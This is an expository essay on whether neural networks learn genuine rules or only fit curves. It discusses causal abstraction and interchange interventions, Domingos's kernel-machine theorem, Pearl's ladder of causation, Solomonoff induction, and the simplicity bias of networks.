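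According to Evans, a speaker tacitly knows the 21-part theory if one inner state explains why they understand all ten sentences about John, another explains why they understand all ten about baldness, and so on. Wright (1986) describes this as the view that a theory of meaning must be sensitive to the causal structure of the states, presumably in the brain, that underlie what speakers are disposed to do.

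Evans's criterion has testable consequences. If a speaker has the 21-part theory, damage to the state for "John" should remove the ability to understand all ten sentences about him and leave the other 90 intact. A speaker who had memorized the sentences one by one could lose "John is bald" and keep "John is happy". The two would also learn differently. A speaker with the theory who picks up a new name from one sentence should immediately understand it in nine others. This is the kind of evidence Quine wanted, because it can distinguish between speakers who agree about every sentence.

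If a network has a rule, removing some internal state should disrupt the cases the rule covers and spare the rest. Losing abilities together isn't enough, since unplugging a computer also removes all its abilities at once. A network with a rule for regular English verbs should have some internal state whose removal disrupts both "plipped" and "ploamphed" but not "went".

Martin Davies developed Evans's idea and argued in 1990 that connectionist networks don't meet the standard. Budding argues that large language models can meet it, citing experiments in which researchers edited facts inside a model. In her example, the model's description of a walk to the Eiffel Tower includes the Brandenburg Gate after an edit moves the tower to Berlin. One internal change alters many related answers, as Evans's criterion requires, although Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

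### Causal abstraction

Researchers can show that a network depends on one of its parts by removing that part, and can learn what the part holds by replacing its contents. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses such replacements to test whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Its example is a network that adds three numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9.

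1. State the hypothesis as an algorithm with intermediate values. Here the algorithm first computes s = x + y and then outputs s + z.
2. Choose a place in the network that might hold s, such as a group of units in a middle layer.
3. Run the network on a second input, copy the numbers that appear at that place, and paste them into a run on the first input. Then compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

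For the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. For (4, 5, 6), s is 9. If the chosen place holds s, pasting its contents into the first run should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. This is called an interchange intervention. One success proves little, because a place that held x + z or y + z would also give 12. Using (4, 6, 9) as the second input tells them apart:

| What the place holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 6, 9) |
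|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

The first row includes places where a probe could read x + y but the network doesn't use it.

There are 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs to swap. If every swap gives the predicted output, and the same is true at the place that holds z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols, for every intervention i on the network and the matching intervention ω(i) on the algorithm,

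τ(result of running the network after i) = result of running the algorithm after ω(i),

where τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. Matches are often imperfect, so researchers report the share of swaps that give the predicted output, known as interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network whose rule is hard to see in its weights. It takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and decides whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being "same" or "different". The calculation simplifies to

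d₁ = |x₁ − x₂|, d₂ = |x₃ − x₄|, output = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)).

An output of 0 means yes, and anything higher means no. If both pairs match, the output is 0. If both pairs differ, d₁ and d₂ are 1, and the output is max(0, −1.98), which is also 0. If only one pair differs, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, meaning no. Two units in the first layer together encode whether x₁ and x₂ match. Replacing their values with those from another input has the same effect on the answer as replacing the result of that comparison in the algorithm "compare each pair, then compare the results". The algorithm is therefore a causal abstraction of the network, though the network contains only numbers such as 1, −1 and −0.99.

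People chose those weights by hand, and trained networks rarely separate quantities so neatly. In a network that had learned this task from examples, researchers found no group of units that held one comparison by itself. Networks often spread information across units. If one unit holds a + b and another holds a − b, neither holds a by itself, but half their sum is a. To replace a without disturbing b, a researcher has to change both units by the same amount. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that searches for such combinations by rotating a layer's coordinates. After a rotation, the two-comparison algorithm matched the trained network.

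Language models tend to match algorithms only partly. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested two networks on logic questions, such as whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The internal steps of one network, which got 88% right, partly matched a logical algorithm, while the other network got 46% right and showed no such match. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied the three-number test to GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add. The early layers mostly kept the numbers separate, and the algorithms fitted the model only partly.

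### Matching any network to any algorithm

A rotation is a limited kind of translation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if translations can be arbitrarily complicated, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The inputs must be countable, meaning that they could in principle be numbered. Each layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart, and must have some pattern that leads to each possible output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

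If each input produces its own pattern in a layer, a complicated translation can identify the input from that pattern, look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and supply whatever pattern leads to the required output. The translation then contains the algorithm, whether or not the network uses it.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the correct answer is Juana. The researchers tested an algorithm that tracks the order of the names, using a second neural network as the translation. The swaps gave the answer the algorithm predicted 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. When the translation was a rotation instead, the match improved over training roughly in step with the model's performance.

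The powerful translation failed on test sentences with names that weren't in the data used to fit it, which suggests that it had memorized facts about particular names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction should take generalization into account.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects implement all sorts of programs. They reply that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm being a good explanation of what the network does. A good explanation should predict new cases. A child who solves the same-or-different task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also manage with up and down arrows. A contrived translation between network and algorithm gives no reason to expect success on new cases.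 The reply is sensible, but in making it they concede that a perfect match on a fixed set of inputs doesn't show much.

Allowing only simple translations partly solves the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even some linear translations can connect causally unrelated features, making the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its measure can't rule out contrived translations, and leaves open how to judge whether a valid match is also a simple, useful explanation.

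### Labels and curves

John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that symbolic systems have these problems too, even though their parts have names. In his example, a diagram shows the season affecting both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and slippery. The calculations don't depend on these words, so the same code could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep and then the next day's productivity. To find out whether a part labelled "rain" tracks rain, someone would have to ignore the label and study how the part behaves, as researchers do with an unlabelled unit in a network. MYCIN would have run the same way if its programmers had replaced *Bacteroides* with a random string throughout.

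A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected to the title, arguing that a model with five unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to understand than one with 5,000. Wentworth seems right that labels don't give symbols their meaning, but the commenter also seems right that a small system is easier to check.

The dispute is about a real difference even if learning a program counts as curve fitting. When Zach Furman proposed that training finds short programs, a program-synthesis researcher replied that learning programs is itself a generalized form of curve fitting. A program does compute a function, and in a broad sense any function is a curve, so "curve or program?" is a poor question. But a table of sums, a procedure for adding and a procedure for computing quus are all curves in this sense, and they still differ in how they handle new inputs and in what happens when someone changes an intermediate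 step.

### Degrees of understanding

A network may also have part of what a rule requires. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding. In conceptual understanding, a single internal feature connects many descriptions of the same thing. In state-of-the-world understanding, the network links features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. In principled understanding, a compact mechanism replaces many memorized facts, and only this level amounts to having a general rule.

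Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. When researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output in the expected way. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the feature never gets that strong in normal use. Swapping the feature's activation between two ordinary inputs would be more informative.

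Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a language model can have both simple and sophisticated mechanisms. It may repeat one passage from memory, answer one question from a shallow correlation, and use a general mechanism for another. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task instead of ranking the whole model. Block's table machine may be a fair comparison for some of a language model's answers, though it is a poor one for the model as a whole.

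### Three tests

These arguments suggest three ways to test a claim that a network has a particular rule: performance outside the training range, compactness, and interventions.

Testing outside the training range means trying inputs that are larger, longer or otherwise unlike the training examples, where tables and heuristics usually fail. The same-or-different network works perfectly on zeros and ones. But it fails on the pairs (1000, 0) and (1, 0). The numbers differ within each pair, so the answer should be yes, but the network outputs 999 − 0.99 × 1001 = 8.01, which means no. It makes this error whenever both differences are nonzero and one is more than 199 times the other. A claim that a network has a rule should therefore state the range of inputs it covers. A network can also fail for an unrelated reason, such as an input format it can't process.

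A solution is compact if its description is much shorter than a list of the cases it handles. Evans's 21 entries are more compact than 100 separate meanings, and the procedure for adding three digits is more compact than a table with 1,000 rows. The number of weights is a poor measure of compactness, since a large network may need only a few of its weights for a given task. The description must include the translation between the network and the rule. Otherwise a researcher could make any solution look compact by moving its complexity into the translation.

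In an intervention test, a researcher first states the rule and then uses it to predict the effect of each swap. The test should include inputs that were not used to choose the location or fit the translation. An untrained network is a useful control, because if it also passes, the result is no evidence of what training produced. Interventions also help somewhat with quus, because a network that computes quus needs a mechanism that responds to whether a number is below 57. Researchers can look for that mechanism even if they never test the network on numbers of 57 or more.

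## The case that networks only fit curves

Testing a network by intervention takes a lot of work. Some critics think the answer is available without it, because the training procedure already limits what a network can contain. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training does nothing except reduce a network's error on its data.
2. The result is therefore a function fitted to that data.
3. A fitted function is reliable only between the data points, or very close to them.
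4. Something that is reliable only there is not a rule.

Few people defend all four. The phrase "curve fitting" comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting." He added that he was very impressed, since nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. He objects that a fitted function contains no model of causes, however well it predicts.

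The same year, the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche distinguished systems that represent knowledge and reason with it from systems that fit a function directly from inputs to outputs. He thought the success of neural networks revealed more about the tasks and the structure of the world than about the networks, because tasks such as recognizing objects had turned out to need only fairly simple functions.

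Zack Davis's essay *Deep Learning Is Function Approximation* (2024) replaces "neural network" throughout with "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximator", to avoid suggesting a trained animal. Davis writes that "the model is the dataset". But he accepts that networks generalize and concedes that functions are so general that he can't rule out one that implements an agent. The best technical case for the third step comes from a theorem by Pedro Domingos.

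### Fitting random labels

Reducing error on the data is almost all training does, although engineers often add a small penalty for large weights. But low error on that data doesn't explain why a network works on new inputs. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2017 with a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. They gave every photograph a random label and trained an ordinary image network on them. The network could learn only which label went with which photograph, and it still got all the training labels right. On new photographs it scored about 10%, which is chance. When trained on the true labels, the same network also got a perfect training score, but it classified more than 85% of new photographs correctly.

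This experiment proves that networks can memorize. The fit was perfect both times, so fit can't be what separates a network that generalizes from one that doesn't. Real labels follow patterns in the pictures, and the network and its training procedure must have an inductive bias towards functions that use those patterns. Whether that bias favors simplicity is a separate question. Training does only reduce error, but that description doesn't identify which solution training reaches, just as four points don't determine a single curve through them.

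### Universal approximation

Both sides cite the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved in several versions around 1989. Take any continuous function f on a bounded region, edges included, and any margin of error ε above zero. Some network with a single middle layer then stays within that margin everywhere in the region:

|f(x) − Σⱼ cⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)| < ε for every x in the region.

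The w's, b's and c's are the network's weights, and σ is the function each unit applies to its total, such as replacing a negative number with zero.

Squaring a number is an easy example. Ten units are enough to compute

max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2) + … + 2·max(0, x − 9).

The network's output equals x² at every whole number from 0 to 10. In between, it follows straight lines that are off by at most 0.25, and more units with closer bends would reduce the error. But there are no bends after 9, so the last line continues at the same slope, and for x = 20 the network outputs 290 instead of 400. It approximates squaring well between 0 and 10 but does not compute the rule itself.

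The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a limited set of examples is enough to pick them out. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, point out that such results concern what networks can represent, not why they generalize. A table that rounds its input to the nearest entry can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, if it has enough rows. With ten divisions for each input number, a function of 100 numbers would need 10¹⁰⁰ rows. No network could learn to recognize photographs by filling in such a table, so successful networks must exploit some structure in the functions they learn. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* suggests that real-world functions suit deep networks because they are often smooth and often break down into a sequence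 of subtasks.

A trained network does compute a fitted function, but this rules out very little, since programs compute functions too. A commenter on Davis's essay objected that the term "function approximator" leaves out how the network gets from input to output. The commenter guessed that an accurate function of manageable size for a game like chess would probably have to look ahead in some way.

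Another commenter argued that calling networks function approximators doesn't predict which functions they will learn. Suppose the input is a string of bits, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the bits in positions 1, 3 and 9 are on. A tiny circuit can compute this. But if the positions are unknown and some of the training answers are wrong, such problems are extremely hard for networks to learn once the strings get long. Yet networks have done very well at predicting the shapes of proteins, which looks far more complicated. Davis replied that a small circuit can still be hard to find among all the others that fit the same evidence. That seems right, but it means the difficulty depends on the search as well as on the function.

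### Domingos's theorem

A kernel machine is an older kind of learning system that stores training examples and compares each new input with them. A function called the kernel, K, measures the similarity of two inputs. The output for a new input x is

y = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b,

or in words, the sum over the stored examples of each example's weight times its similarity to x, plus a constant. A common choice of kernel falls off quickly with distance. With K = e^(−(x − x′)²) and the four doubling pairs, an input of 10 has almost no similarity to any stored example, so the output is just the constant.

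Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a network's output has this form if gradient descent takes very small steps. The reasoning goes as follows. At each moment, the error on training example xᵢ pushes the weights in some direction. This push also changes the output for x, and it changes it a lot if the two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways. Domingos measures this similarity by multiplying the two lists of slopes, weight by weight, and adding up the results. He then sums over the whole training run:

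K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt.

This is the path kernel, where ∇y(x) is the list of slopes of the output for x, one for each weight, and t is training time. The coefficient aᵢ is an average of how strongly the error on example i pushed the network to change during training, and b is the output of the untrained network.

Domingos concludes that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples. He thinks this explains why networks sometimes reproduce those examples and can fail on inputs far from any of them. He also doubts that deep learning discovers new representations because, on his account, gradient descent only selects features from a space that the network's design fixes in advance.

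The theorem applies to the one-weight network that learned to double. Its output is w times x, so the slope is x, and the similarity of two inputs is their product. Each pair pushes on the weight in proportion to the square of its input (1, 4, 9 and 16, which add up to 30). The final weight of 2 therefore divides among the examples like this:

| Training pair | Share of the final weight | Contribution for x = 5 | Contribution for x = 1,000 |
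|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0.067 | 0.33 | 66.7 |
| 2 → 4 | 0.267 | 1.33 | 266.7 |
| 3 → 6 | 0.6 | 3 | 600 |
| 4 → 8 | 1.067 | 5.33 | 1,066.7 |
| Total | 2 | 10 | 2,000 |

The network is a weighted comparison with four examples, and it is also exactly the rule "double the input", which works at 1,000 as well as at 5. A network can therefore be a kernel machine and still implement a rule. Whether it does depends on the kernel, and the right kernel for doubling is the product of the two inputs.

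In larger networks, training changes the kernel. Suppose a network receives x together with an irrelevant number z, and computes p²x + q²z with two adjustable weights p and q. The kernel measures the similarity of two inputs (x, z) and (x′, z′) as 4p²xx′ + 4q²zz′. If both weights start at 0.5, this is xx′ + zz′, so x and z count equally. If the correct answer is always 2x, training moves p² toward 2 and q² toward 0, and the similarity approaches 8xx′. The network still "compares inputs with stored examples", but it has learned a comparison that ignores z.

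Guo and colleagues make the same point about real networks. The best networks clearly outperform kernel machines that use the untrained network's kernel, which suggests that the kernel's changes during training matter. In their experiments, the kernel gradually came to group inputs by category. They still agree with Domingos about representations, arguing that the network's design fixes the space of available features. This is true but weak, because in a large network that space can include the intermediate steps of a great many algorithms.

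Domingos's formula also has a technical problem, which he acknowledges. In an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients are the same for every new input, but in his formula aᵢ and b depend on x. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence difficult to interpret. If coefficients can vary freely with the input, a formula of this shape can describe almost any function. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, describe the result as an ensemble of kernel machines rather than a machine with a single kernel. They fixed the problem for networks that sort inputs into categories with a standard error measure, and their version is exact even for the step sizes that engineers use. The theorem is therefore reasonably sound mathematically. But it applies to every such network, whatever the network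 has learned, so it can't show that none of them learned a rule.

Courtois and colleagues also tested how far networks extrapolate. On simple tasks, their networks found the right function and computed it correctly outside the training data too. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on shapes too different from the training examples. Domingos's formula was the same in both cases, so the researchers had to test the networks to find the difference.

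### What counts as "between the points"

When each input is a single number, it is clear what lies between the data points. When each input consists of many numbers, "between" usually means inside the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs (with nonnegative weights that add up to 1). In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

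Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that networks almost never work inside the convex hull of their training data. If points are drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, it takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them before a new point is likely to fall within the hull of the others. For 100 dimensions, that is more than ten trillion points, and a colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. In standard image collections, they found that test images practically never fell inside the hull of the training images.

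When all the pictures are pure black and white, any picture that isn't in the training data is certain to be outside the hull, even if it differs from a training picture by a single pixel. If black is coded as 0 and white as 1, an average of several pictures has a 0 or 1 at a given pixel only if they all agree there. For the average to be pure black and white, they must agree at every pixel, which makes them all the same picture.

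If fitted functions worked only inside the convex hull of their training data, image recognition would be impossible. A critic can fairly reply that "between the points" was never meant so literally, and that a picture with one changed pixel is obviously close to the data. The hull argument also doesn't show that networks have rules, because a program that copies the label of the most similar training picture gives many correct answers outside the hull too. But the critic now needs another measure of closeness. If it is distance in pixels, moving an object slightly can put the new picture far from the original. If it is similarity in the network's own representation, how far the network can generalize depends on what it has learned, which was the original question.

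Many networks fail on inputs unlike their training data, and that observation is all that remains of the third step. The ten-unit squaring network fails this way, but the doubling network doesn't.

### Prediction and explanation in statistics

Chomsky's complaint that prediction isn't explanation has a counterpart within statistics. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that his field had two cultures. One group assumes a fairly simple model of how the data arose and uses it to explain the data, while the other makes no such assumption and judges a model by its predictions, however complicated it is. Breiman thought statistics relied too much on the first approach. Boaz Barak's essay *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* gives an example in which both approaches are useful. Someone who wants to use patients' genes to predict who will get a disease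 should use the most accurate model available, but a researcher looking for a few genes to study in the laboratory needs a model simple enough to understand.

Bradley Efron, another statistician, replied that Breiman seemed to be arguing for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He later conceded that Breiman had been more prescient, since pure prediction methods had taken over much of the field.

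Barak places machine learning firmly in the prediction culture, but he thinks deep learning differs from that culture's older methods. The code is the same as for fitting any statistical model, but the results remind him of a student learning mathematics, who develops skills on one kind of problem that help with others. Similarly, a network trained on unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in missing parts, can produce a representation from which a simple linear model can identify a picture's category. Mixing several sources of data also tends to help these networks, though it can make an ordinary statistical model worse.

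His best evidence is an experiment he ran with Yamini Bansal and Preetum Nakkiran. They joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with labels, and the combined network performed almost as well as the originals. Training on two different error measures had evidently produced similar internal representations, which is surprising if a network is only a fit to one measure. The experiment doesn't show that either network had learned a rule, because networks, like students taking exams, can do well by using shortcuts.

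Breiman's distinction also depends partly on what people want from a model. A network could contain an exact procedure, but that procedure would be useless as an explanation until someone extracted it.

### Pearl's ladder of causation

Pearl's objection would apply even to a network that predicted perfectly. He arranges questions about cause and effect on a ladder with three rungs:

| Rung | Question | In symbols |
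|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is Y if I see X? | P(Y given X = x) |
| Intervention | How likely is Y if I make X happen? | P(Y given do(X = x)) |
| Counterfactual | Given what did happen, what would Y have been if X had been different? | P(Yₓ given X = x′, Y = y′) |

Suppose that a barometer reads low on half of all days, and that a storm follows on exactly those days. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 1. If air pressure drives both the barometer and the weather, pushing the needle down by hand leaves the chance of a storm at one half. If the needle itself caused storms, pushing it down would raise the chance to 1. The records would be identical in both cases, so no amount of them can show which case is true.

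*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) turned this limit into a general theorem that answering questions on one rung of the hierarchy takes information from that rung or a higher one. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, 2021) showed that the theorem still holds for neural networks, despite universal approximation, because a network may be able to represent the right causal model but the data don't determine which model is right.

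This is a real limit, but it applies to every learner. A symbolic program or a human scientist with only the barometer records would face it too. The ladder concerns what the data contain and what a learner assumes, so it doesn't show that networks in particular can't find rules. A network could learn an exact rule for predicting storms from barometer readings without learning which causes which.

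Fokoué (2026) argues in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that the limit applies to language models because they learn only from observational data, and that any apparent causal reasoning comes from regularities in the text. But text is an unusual kind of observation because it can describe interventions. For example, a language model's ordinary training data can include a report that someone pushed the needle and the weather stayed fine.

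Pearl came to accept this. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), an interview with his co-author Dana Mackenzie, he said that the ladder's restrictions no longer held, because text may contain information from the upper rungs. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal would have lived if one soldier hadn't fired. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the other soldier's shot would have killed him anyway. Pearl still denied that it had a causal model, saying that it would need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same structure. His judgement was about a chatbot in 2023, and tests on new problems can check claims of this kind.

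In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting causal facts from their training text. Recitation should work less well on unfamiliar cases. Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared people with four language models on problems in which two causes can produce the same effect, as when either rain or a sprinkler can wet a pavement. They asked how likely one event was, given information about the others. GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers, but GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude often came closer to the correct reasoning than people did. These results are hard to explain if the models were only reciting single facts, although a model could have learned the general pattern of such problems from text.

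Pearl put reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards, at "level one and three-fourths". He said a program that learns chess this way finds out which of the moves it tried work better, but can infer nothing about a move it hasn't tried. That is true of a program that keeps a separate table entry for every situation and action. Davis describes how researchers got past this limit in 2013 with Atari games. In Pong, the exact positions and speeds of the ball and paddles almost never recur, so such a table is useless. The researchers replaced it with a network, which could choose sensible actions in new situations. It is harder to use this example to answer Pearl's other point, that a program using reinforcement learning can't work out the combined effect of two actions it has only tried separately.

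In an interview with The Peterman Post, Pearl proposed a stricter test. The system would get raw records of patients, some of whom smoke and some of whom have cancer, and could run a few experiments but not read any articles. He doubted that a language model could pass. This is a good test because it removes the human explanations a model might copy. Small networks that learn only from sums or lists of game moves partly meet this condition, since their data include no statement of the rules.

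## The case that training finds short programs

The random-label experiment showed that the same network can either memorize or generalize. If training often finds rules, something must favour them over lookup tables. An old proposal is that learners should prefer short explanations.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into an exact method of prediction. The data are a string of symbols, and every computer program that reproduces them is a hypothesis about where they came from. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. To predict the next symbol, the method adds up the weights of the programs that output each possible symbol next.

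Suppose that only three programs reproduce the four doubling pairs, and that they are 10, 12 and 15 bits long (real ones would be longer). Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1. If the first and third programs output 10 for x = 5 and the second outputs 34, the method gives 10 a probability of 33/41, or about 80%. If the answer turns out to be 10, the method eliminates the second program, because it rules out programs for wrong outputs and never for length alone.

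The method has a guarantee that assumes very little about the data. Its error on each symbol is measured in bits of surprise, with one bit for giving the right symbol a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and so on. If some program of L bits predicts the data perfectly, that program's weight alone keeps the total surprise to at most L bits, however long the data run. The method can therefore give the right symbol a probability below 1/2 fewer than L times.

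Nobody can run it. A program that has been running for a year might eventually reproduce the data or might run forever, and no general procedure can tell which. Even simplified versions take exponential time.

### A table and a rule, measured in bits

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112, adds them, and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to store, so the full table takes about 87,000 bits. One line of Python prints the same table:

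```
print([(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)])
```

The program has 58 characters, or 464 bits at 8 bits per character. In Solomonoff's method, its weight is more than 2^86,000 times that of a program that stores the whole table.

A more practical relative of the method is the minimum description length principle. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) states it as choosing the hypothesis H that minimizes

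|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data D with its help. A rule that is nearly right pays for its mistakes in the second term.

Whether the rule is shorter than the table depends on how much data there is. The expression (a+b)%113 takes 72 bits by itself. Storing the answers to five sums takes only 34 bits, so the table is shorter until the eleventh sum, when the rule becomes shorter. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours memorizing when examples are scarce.

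For a network that predicts probabilities, the usual training error is the second term, |D:H|. Ordinary training has no term for |H|, so any preference for short hypotheses must come from somewhere else.

### Furman's hypothesis

In January 2026 Zach Furman hypothesized that deep learning is a tractable form of program synthesis, meaning that training searches for simple programs that explain the data. He said that many researchers already held some version of this view. He defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, as a logic gate takes two or three bits. Without this limit, a single piece could take all the inputs at once and act as a lookup table.

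His direct evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered, including a small one that learned a trigonometric method for addition modulo 113. He admits that such clean results are rare and might be exceptions, so he adds three indirect arguments.

One is about how networks escape the "curse of dimensionality". To approximate every function of d inputs to within an error of ε, a method needs roughly ε^(−d/r) adjustable numbers, where r measures how smooth the functions are. For 100 inputs, r = 2 and an error of 0.1, that is 10⁵⁰. Furman thinks real networks manage with far fewer because the functions they learn are composed of simple steps, which deep networks can represent cheaply. For example, two units can compute

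t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Ten layers of two units can apply t ten times in a row, and the result is a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. A network with a single middle layer needs a unit for each bend, or 1,023 units instead of 20. This is good evidence that deep networks can hold multi-step programs cheaply. It is weaker evidence that training finds them, and Furman concedes that real problems might have some other helpful structure.

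He also argues that his hypothesis explains why networks with far too many weights still generalize. In the random-label experiment, 50,000 random labels in ten categories contain about 166,000 bits, so a program that reproduces them almost certainly can't be much shorter than that. The real labels follow patterns that a shorter program can use. On Furman's account, training finds the short program when there is one and otherwise finds something like a lookup table. Adding weights makes longer programs possible, but training is still biased towards short ones. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit any other bias towards patterns in the pictures.

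The remaining argument is that different networks often converge. Networks with different random starting weights, and even different designs, can end up with representations so similar that a linear map turns one into the other. Furman compares this to engineers in separate traditions arriving at the arch. He acknowledges that gradient descent might instead steer networks towards the same kind of solution whether or not it is the best one. One of his examples, the model CLIP, represents a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" in similar ways. This example is weak evidence because CLIP's designers trained it to match pictures with captions.

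### Two gaps in the hypothesis

Furman admits that nobody has a good definition of a program inside a space of continuous weights. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) points out that program codes are discrete and don't form an interesting space. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign can alter every answer, and no program lies halfway between the two. But weights can move gradually from a setting that stores a table to one that carries out an algorithm, and the network's outputs change gradually with them, so it is hard to say where the table becomes the algorithm. Furman's best clue is that some units never become active. A network with such units behaves like a smaller one, so its effective size can change as its weights move.

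The other gap in the argument is how training finds a short program. The one-line program above is one of more than 10¹³⁹ bit strings of its length, far too many to try, and gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position. Furman speculates that simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones, which would let training build a solution in stages.

This can't be true of every short program, since networks have great trouble with the odd-or-even problem about three hidden bits, even though a tiny circuit can solve it. A program-synthesis researcher who debated the essay with Furman expected training to find fairly simple solutions that are modular in many ways but have a lot of fragile coupling between their parts. That seems a better guess than the shortest program.

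### Random networks favour simple functions

A preference for simplicity could come from the way weights determine functions. Suppose a computer reads 100 random bits as a program and stops reading when the program is complete. If a program takes 10 bits, the other 90 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰ different strings run it. Only 2⁵⁰ strings run a given 50-bit program. The 10-bit program therefore comes up 2⁴⁰ times as often, even though the bits are chosen at random.

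In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis looked for the same effect in networks. Their networks took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and gave an output of 0 or 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times, without any training, and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, and all of these were simple. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice.

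To measure simplicity, the researchers wrote each function's 128 outputs in a row and applied a standard compression method, which shortens strings with repeating patterns. The results fit a bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Extrapolating from their sample, they estimated that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by a factor of about 10³⁹.

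This resembles Solomonoff's weighting, but the bound only sets an upper limit on the probability of complex functions, so a simple function can still be unlikely. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) makes this point and proves that such networks tend to produce functions whose output stays the same when many inputs change. Checking whether an odd number of inputs are on takes only a short rule, but the answer flips whenever any single input changes, so these networks are unlikely to produce that function.

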